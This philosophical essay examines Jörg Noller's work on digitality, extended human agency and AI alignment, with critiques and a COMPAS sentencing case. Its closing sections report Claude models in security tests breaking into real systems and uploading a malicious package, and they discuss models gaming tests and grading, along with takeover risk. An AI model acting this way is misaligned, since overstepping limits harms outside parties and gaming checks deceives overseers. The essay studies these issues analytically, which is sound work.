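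Kant also distinguished the public use of reason, in which a person addresses the whole reading public as a scholar, from the private use, in which she acts in an official post. An army officer has to obey an order but may publish an argument against it. Noller uses this distinction to correct the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who describes a "frictionless" sphere of information in which digital processes blend into everyday life. On Noller's reading, Floridi's account is morally neutral, so it may be compatible with totalitarian uses of people's preferences. Noller hopes that AI can instead support the public use of reason by linking the interests, knowledge and emotions of many people, which he calls a "transsubjective" context. But people's preferences can be linked without any public reasoning, as when an online shop combines the preferences of millions of customers who never give each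 other reasons.

Noller also wants AI to fit into life without friction. This is in tension with his appeal to Kant, because thinking for oneself often starts when something doesn't run smoothly. In the 2023 conversation, Krämer worried that computers working in "real time" reduce the distance that slow thinking needs, and Gramelsberger wanted philosophers to question whatever people take for granted. Krämer also doubted that anyone can fully understand how large language models work. If she is right, even enlightened users have to live with ignorance they cannot remove, and Krämer said she was still looking for an account of how that could work.

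In *Digitalität*, Noller argues that users overcome digital immaturity by contributing to the internet rather than treating it as a store of information or something to consume. His "virtual imperative", which Zolles quotes, is to act so that your networking enlarges the virtual space of action, meaning the places where people act online, such as YouTube. Noller excludes the dark web and fake-news networks because they do not connect coherently with the rest of the internet, but Bös finds the rule incomplete because Noller doesn't say when disagreement becomes incoherence, or where free speech ends. The rule also departs from Kant, who equates maturity with thinking for oneself, because people can contribute a great deal by forwarding every rumour, and can think for themselves while silently checking what they read.

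Noller later wrote a book on the subject, *Was ist digitale Aufklärung?* (2024), which extends Kant's idea of maturity to the use of media, including AI. The title of a talk listed in RWTH Aachen's *Programm Tagung Digitale Aufklärung* (2025) pairs digital maturity with "epistemic autonomy", or independence in forming beliefs. Epistemic autonomy is closer to Kant than the virtual imperative is, because even someone who only reads and says nothing can have it.

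### Third nature

Noller has also described digitality as a "third nature". First nature is what physics can describe completely. Second nature is culture, including learned habits that come to feel natural, such as table manners. In *Dritte Natur?*, another abstract for the 2019 conference, he asked whether thorough digitalization creates something distinct from both, in which space and time work differently. He proposed three categories for it: interobjectivity, transsubjectivity and "atopic presentism", which is roughly presence without a place. *Digitalität* keeps the first two but replaces the third with "ubipresence", the availability of digital objects anywhere and at any time.

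He has since widened the idea. His article in the journal *Topoi*, according to the abstract on PhilPeople, treats third nature as a hybrid that arises when the other natures interact, and uses the term both normatively and descriptively. The article deals with the Anthropocene, the age in which human beings reshape the earth, so a river that engineers manage with dams and sensors might be an example. This wider version is easier to defend because the river mixes natural processes with human purposes. Manners on a video call look like ordinary culture, and it is hard to see why they need a third nature.

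### The reception of *Digitalität*

Jana Baum reviewed the book in the *Philosophisches Jahrbuch* in 2024. According to *Jana Baum reviews "Digitality" by Jörg Noller* (2024), a notice from CAIS, a German institute for internet research, she analyses the book's main theses and highlights its contribution to the philosophy of the digital world. The notice includes no objections by Baum.

Zolles recommends the book to people who teach about media and welcomes its attempt to make philosophy a leading discipline again. But he finds the second half thinner and is not sure readers will accept such a quick mixture of Kant, phenomenology, media theory and game studies. He would also have liked more history, since avant-garde artists experimented with similar forms decades ago.

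Zolles and Bös both doubt that the internet is as open as Noller makes it sound. Zolles points out that whether people can and want to take part depends on their social background. Bös adds that large companies can restrict access to data or shut out other developers on a whim, and that even Wikipedia is run by a minority. These are serious objections, because Noller holds that the internet removes the distinction between authors and readers. Noller replies that his account is "weakly normative", meaning that it also sets out a vision to work towards. That is a fair reply, but it makes it harder to tell when he is describing the internet and when he is saying what it should become.

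Bös thinks the book is at its best on digitality and virtualization. But he finds that it lacks concrete examples, and he sometimes cannot tell whether Noller is writing about present or future technology. He is also surprised that Noller ignores functionalism, the theory that a state is mental because of the role it plays, not the material that realizes it. Noller says much the same about virtual reality, and philosophers of mind have spent decades on objections to functionalism. Finally, Bös objects that Noller calls the book a philosophy of the digital lifeworld in its subtitle but never specifies what he means by "lifeworld" or engages with what phenomenologists have written about technology.

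## Does AI act on its own, and what would align it with human aims?

Noller argues that AI extends what people do and does not act on its own. He calls this view extended human agency and has developed it in five papers since 2024. He is mainly concerned with artificial neural networks, which learn patterns from large amounts of data, and lately with the large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

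### The four views he rejects

In *Extended human agency* (2024), Noller contrasts his view with four others. Suppose a tenant uses the translation program DeepL to write to her landlord in German. On the simulation account, the program imitates a translator. On the instrumentalist account, it is a mere tool, like a dictionary. On the anthropomorphic account, it resembles a human translator. On the "indifference" account, human and machine intelligence will eventually merge, as the futurist Ray Kurzweil predicts.

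Noller thinks these views look for intelligence in a thing, either an object or a subject, when they should look for it in a process that includes people. He made the same argument against Misselhorn. He also gives this answer to John Searle, who argued that a computer handles symbols by their form without grasping their meaning. For Noller, this matters only if we consider the machine by itself. When the tenant uses DeepL to complain about the boiler, she means something, the landlord understands it, and the program serves her purpose whether or not it understands German.

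That works as long as the translation is right. If the program picks the wrong sense of a word and the tenant can't read German, she sends a letter that says something she didn't mean. So even on Noller's view, the program extends her agency only if it preserves her meaning.

### The extension relation

The American philosopher Don Ihde described four ways people relate to technology. In an embodiment relation, we experience the world through a device, as with glasses. In a hermeneutic relation, we read the device to learn about the world, as with a thermometer. In an alterity relation, we encounter the device as something other than ourselves, and Ihde put computers in this group. In a background relation, the device works unnoticed, like central heating.

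Noller argues that AI fits none of these relations. Embodiment comes closest, but glasses are an artefact, whereas AI is a process in which people take part. A thermometer needs someone to read it, but AI also needs people to supply the texts and pictures it learns from. He rules out alterity because the line between human and machine is blurring, and background because treating AI as background would understate its importance.

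He therefore adds a fifth, the extension relation. People put meanings and purposes into what they write, and training turns those texts into patterns. A user then brings her own purpose, and algorithms, which Noller understands as abstract instructions for action, help her achieve it. The tenant's letter draws on the letters of many strangers, and it may end up in the training data of a later program. Noller builds on Andy Clark and David Chalmers, who argued in 1998 that things outside a person's head, such as a forgetful man's notebook, can be part of that person's thinking. He extends their idea from thinking to acting, with language as the link, because language carries intentions as well as information.

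Noller's case against Ihde's list is uneven. Ihde was describing how technology appears to the person using it, and one technology can appear in several ways. A spam filter, for example, uses AI and works in the background, even if it is important. Noller's best argument, that people supply the data, concerns how AI is made, which a user may never notice. The argument also leaves open whose agency AI extends. A novelist whose books a company used as data without asking her has helped extend other people's agency, but perhaps not her own.

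### Where the purposes come from

For Noller, intelligence is at minimum the capacity to realize purposes, whether they are a being's own ("autonomous" intelligence) or set by something else ("heteronomous" intelligence). He can therefore call AI intelligent while denying that it sets its own purposes. For example, a chess program pursues checkmate very well in a game that people chose for it.

Noller disagrees here with Luciano Floridi, his co-editor on a book about digital politics. Floridi calls AI systems artificial agents and allows for a "mindless morality", in which something without intelligence or free will can still count as a moral agent. He thinks we can hold such systems accountable, though responsibility belongs to the people who made them. He compares this to parents, who share responsibility for how their child behaves but eventually stop being legally accountable for it.

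Floridi describes people and machines in terms of information. Noller objects to this level of abstraction, meaning the features that a description picks out. He prefers to describe them in terms of purposes, because he wants one level that fits both persons and AI as we meet them in everyday life. But Floridi's level also covers both, so that is no reason to prefer purposes. Noller would have to show that purposes matter more than information for the question being asked. They probably do when we want to know whom to blame, but less so when we want to know whether to switch something off.

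Noller also rejects the idea that people and machines share responsibility. In his view, people are responsible for the data, which should be as neutral as possible, and for the training, which should reflect human purposes. He claims that seeing AI this way helps with both bias and opacity. This is plausible for bias, since people can correct what people have written, but much less plausible for opacity. A doctor who knows that people labelled every training image still doesn't know why the network flagged a particular patient's scan.

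*Connectionism about human agency* (2025; online December 2024) takes its title from connectionism, the theory that thinking arises in networks of simple linked units. Noller later cites the paper for the idea that AI belongs to an "evolving ecology" of extended human agency. This idea shifts the emphasis from one user and one program to the network of people, data and algorithms around them.

### Language models and the charge of harmony

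He develops this network view in *4E cognition and the coevolution of human–AI interaction* (2025). The four Es are the claims that thinking is embodied (shaped by the body), embedded (in social and material surroundings), enactive (arising through activity) and extended (into tools). Language models fit this only partly because they have no body, but unlike a notebook they respond, so Noller calls them "linguistic enactors". People and AI also "coevolve", because what people click and write becomes training data for systems that influence what people click and write next.

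In the paper, Noller says that language models predict the next token (a word or part of a word) by recombining statistical regularities, not by "pursuing ends of their own". He concedes that it may be misleading to call AI itself teleological, although his 2024 subtitle included the phrase "a teleological account of AI". On his revised account, AI affects which intentions people can form, much as architecture and public institutions do.

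Critics object that theories of this kind assume people and technology work well together. Jesper Aagaard calls this the "dogma of harmony" and points to "digital akrasia", in which devices lead people to act against their better judgement. Jan Slaby writes of "mind invasion", in which technologies shape people's feelings and habits from outside, often for an institution's benefit. Haraldsen argues that many digital systems bring a company's "economic agency" into the user's own thinking.

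Noller accepts most of this. He agrees that AI can conflict with its users' purposes, and at one point calls it a "semi-agentive technology" that often pursues goals on behalf of others. This answers the charge that he assumes harmony between AI and its users, but it makes the phrase "extended human agency" less reassuring. A video feed that keeps someone up until two in the morning extends the company's agency and restricts the viewer's. Noller needs a further standard to call that a misuse of AI, because the idea that AI extends human agency doesn't provide one.

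In "A Kantian Critique of Artificial Intelligence", Noller focuses on rational autonomy. According to the abstract on PhilPeople, he turns from what AI systems can do to the conditions under which people interact with them. This approach fits the video feed better, because whether the viewer is still directing her own attention doesn't depend on how capable the feed is.

### Why language models make things up

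Noller treats hallucination, in which a model states something false as fluently as something true, as a test of his account. He regards it as a structural feature of language models, because predicting the next token favours what sounds plausible. He cites Kalai and colleagues' finding that training rewards confident answers over admissions of ignorance, much as an exam rewards guessing when a blank answer scores zero. He also discusses model collapse, in which models trained repeatedly on their own output lose rare but important patterns.

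He adds to these technical explanations that models lack the embodied, situated experience that connects human speech with the world, and that users trust them too readily. He proposes that people and machines regulate each other. The point about trust is sound, since an invented court ruling does most of its damage when a lawyer relies on it. The point about embodiment fits badly with his claim earlier in the paper that Searle's distinction between handling symbols and grasping meaning becomes "less decisive", because a model that produces fluent sentences without any grounding in experience is close to what Searle described.

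Noller's acknowledgements give an example of extended agency. He used ChatGPT for "linguistic revision and idea development", and he states that the arguments are his own and that he reviewed everything critically. Responsibility is easy to assign in this case because there is a single author. For AI in general, Noller argues that responsibility cannot rest with the user or designer alone and emerges from the whole "ecology of interaction". But someone wrongly refused a loan by an automated system needs a particular person or institution to respond to her complaint, which an ecology cannot do.

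### Alignment through a normative interface

Saša Josifović, a philosopher at the University of Cologne, and Noller take up that problem in *Agency and alignment* (*AI & Society*, 2026). Alignment usually means getting AI systems to do what people want or ought to want, and one common approach is to have the system infer people's values from their choices or ratings. Josifović and Noller reject models that treat values as "inferable data". In their view, alignment comes from fitting AI into practices that norms already govern, and people remain ultimately responsible.

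It might not be possible to read values off from data. Suppose, for example, that judges in one district have for years given harsher sentences to defendants from poor neighbourhoods. A system that learns from those sentences will learn the harshness too. A defence lawyer can criticize the sentences by appealing to the norm that courts should treat like cases alike, but that norm isn't a pattern in the records. Developers can partly address this problem by training a model on written principles as well as past behaviour. Someone would still have to decide what the principles require in a new case and take responsibility for that decision.

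Josifović and Noller propose a "normative interface", an arrangement that connects what a machine does with human norms. They base the proposal on practical autonomy, the human capacity to act for reasons and take responsibility where others can demand a justification. The interface has to secure teleological coherence, so that the machine serves the purpose of the practice it is used in; normative intelligibility, so that people can understand and assess its output in terms of reasons; and accountability.

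Josifović and Noller use law as their model because courts already require reasons and assign roles. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a vendor's summary, quotes their article as calling law a "normatively explicit domain". *Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law* (Boeglin, 2026) also argues for a "law-first" approach, and observes that earlier writers pictured law as an umpire who calls foul on AI from above. Josifović and Noller are more interested in how legal institutions make people justify what they do than in law as a set of rules for machines.

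### A judge with a risk score

*State v. Loomis*, a 2016 Wisconsin Supreme Court case discussed in *AI for Justice or Justice for AI?*, shows what the three conditions would demand. Eric Loomis had accepted a plea deal that left his sentence to the judge's discretion. The judge ordered a report on him, which included a score from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates the risk of reoffending. The state Supreme Court allowed courts to consider such scores but not to let them determine the sentence, and it required a warning about their limits.

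COMPAS does poorly on coherence. Its makers designed it to help prison and probation services decide on treatment and supervision, but a sentence also has to fit the seriousness of the crime, and a man who is likely to reoffend may still deserve a short one. It does worse on intelligibility, because the company kept its formula secret, so Loomis could dispute the facts about himself but not how the program weighed them. Accountability looks better, since a named judge imposed the sentence and a higher court reviewed it. But a judge who sees "high risk" before deciding may be influenced by it and then find other reasons for the same sentence.

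A language model would make this last problem harder. It could draft the judge's reasons as well as produce a score, and a clear, well-organized draft might still rely on a precedent that doesn't exist. On Josifović and Noller's view, the judge would have to be able to defend the reasoning as her own, not just sign it. A good interface might make her record a provisional view before she sees the draft, check every citation, and give the defence a chance to challenge whatever the model contributed. These steps would take time, and courts usually adopt such tools to save it.

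The proposal is strongest where institutions like these exist. It helps less with an AI system that works quickly, outside any courtroom, and takes steps nobody reviews. Josifović and Noller say alignment needs more than a technical architecture, which leaves room for technical work. Their proposal needs that work, because even the best-designed interface will fail if the system behind it doesn't stay within the limits people set.

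### Purposes that nobody chose

Noller's description of language models as associative predictors that do no causal reasoning now looks too modest. His papers of 2024 and 2025 predate the developments described here, so the comparison is not his own. Models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. In December 2026 Google DeepMind posted a proof of one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, a set of predictions in number theory. Radar Digital reported that a team of AI agents did the work under the guidance of the mathematician Carlo Pagano. Describing that work as "recombining statistical regularities" explains very little about how the agents managed it. But the proof is not evidence against Noller's claim about purposes, because mathematicians had posed the problem decades earlier and Pagano guided the work.

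*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes cases that are harder for him to explain. During security tests, Claude models broke into real outside systems. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. People set the tasks, but nobody wanted the models to break into a real company.

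Noller's best reply is that the models chose only means, not ends. Popa argues a version of this in *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, saying that AI systems can identify and pursue goals but are not morally responsible, because they depend on human goals and values built into their design. *Delegated agency and moral responsibility in artificial intelligence* similarly places responsibility with those who design and delegate. Noller could accept both and say that Anthropic, which set up the tests, must answer for them. This seems right as an account of blame.

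Noller defines heteronomous intelligence as pursuing a purpose supplied by something else. He then assumes, but doesn't show, that the purpose comes from a human who has it in mind. Training can give a model a different purpose. If developers reward a model for passing tests, it may learn to aim at passing them by any means, an aim that the model didn't freely choose and the developers didn't intend. *From the logic of coordination to goal-directed reasoning* reports a related criticism of theories that derive an artefact's purpose from its designers' intentions, which is that they don't explain how artefacts acquire new functions.

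Paul Christiano, who pioneered the training of AI on human feedback, fears something of this kind. According to Forbes Australia, he told a Toronto audience in November 2026 that he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, because training rewards models for scoring well rather than for being helpful, and they are learning to exploit the grading. Noller, by contrast, wants to replace the "oppositional approach", which treats AI as a potential danger to people, with a "systemic" one, which treats it as embedded among people, laws and social norms. He takes both terms from Thomas Powers and Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, whose description of the system also includes "other artificial agents", a category Noller rejects.

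The two approaches are more compatible than Noller suggests, because something can be part of a system and still endanger the people in it. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung 2025) argues that future general AI poses catastrophic risks if it is misaligned, and that aligned AI creates a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse by people. Noller's theory deals well with misuse, where a machine helps someone carry out a bad purpose on a larger scale. To account for misalignment, he would have to accept that a system can pursue an aim no person gave it, even if he still declines to call it an agent.
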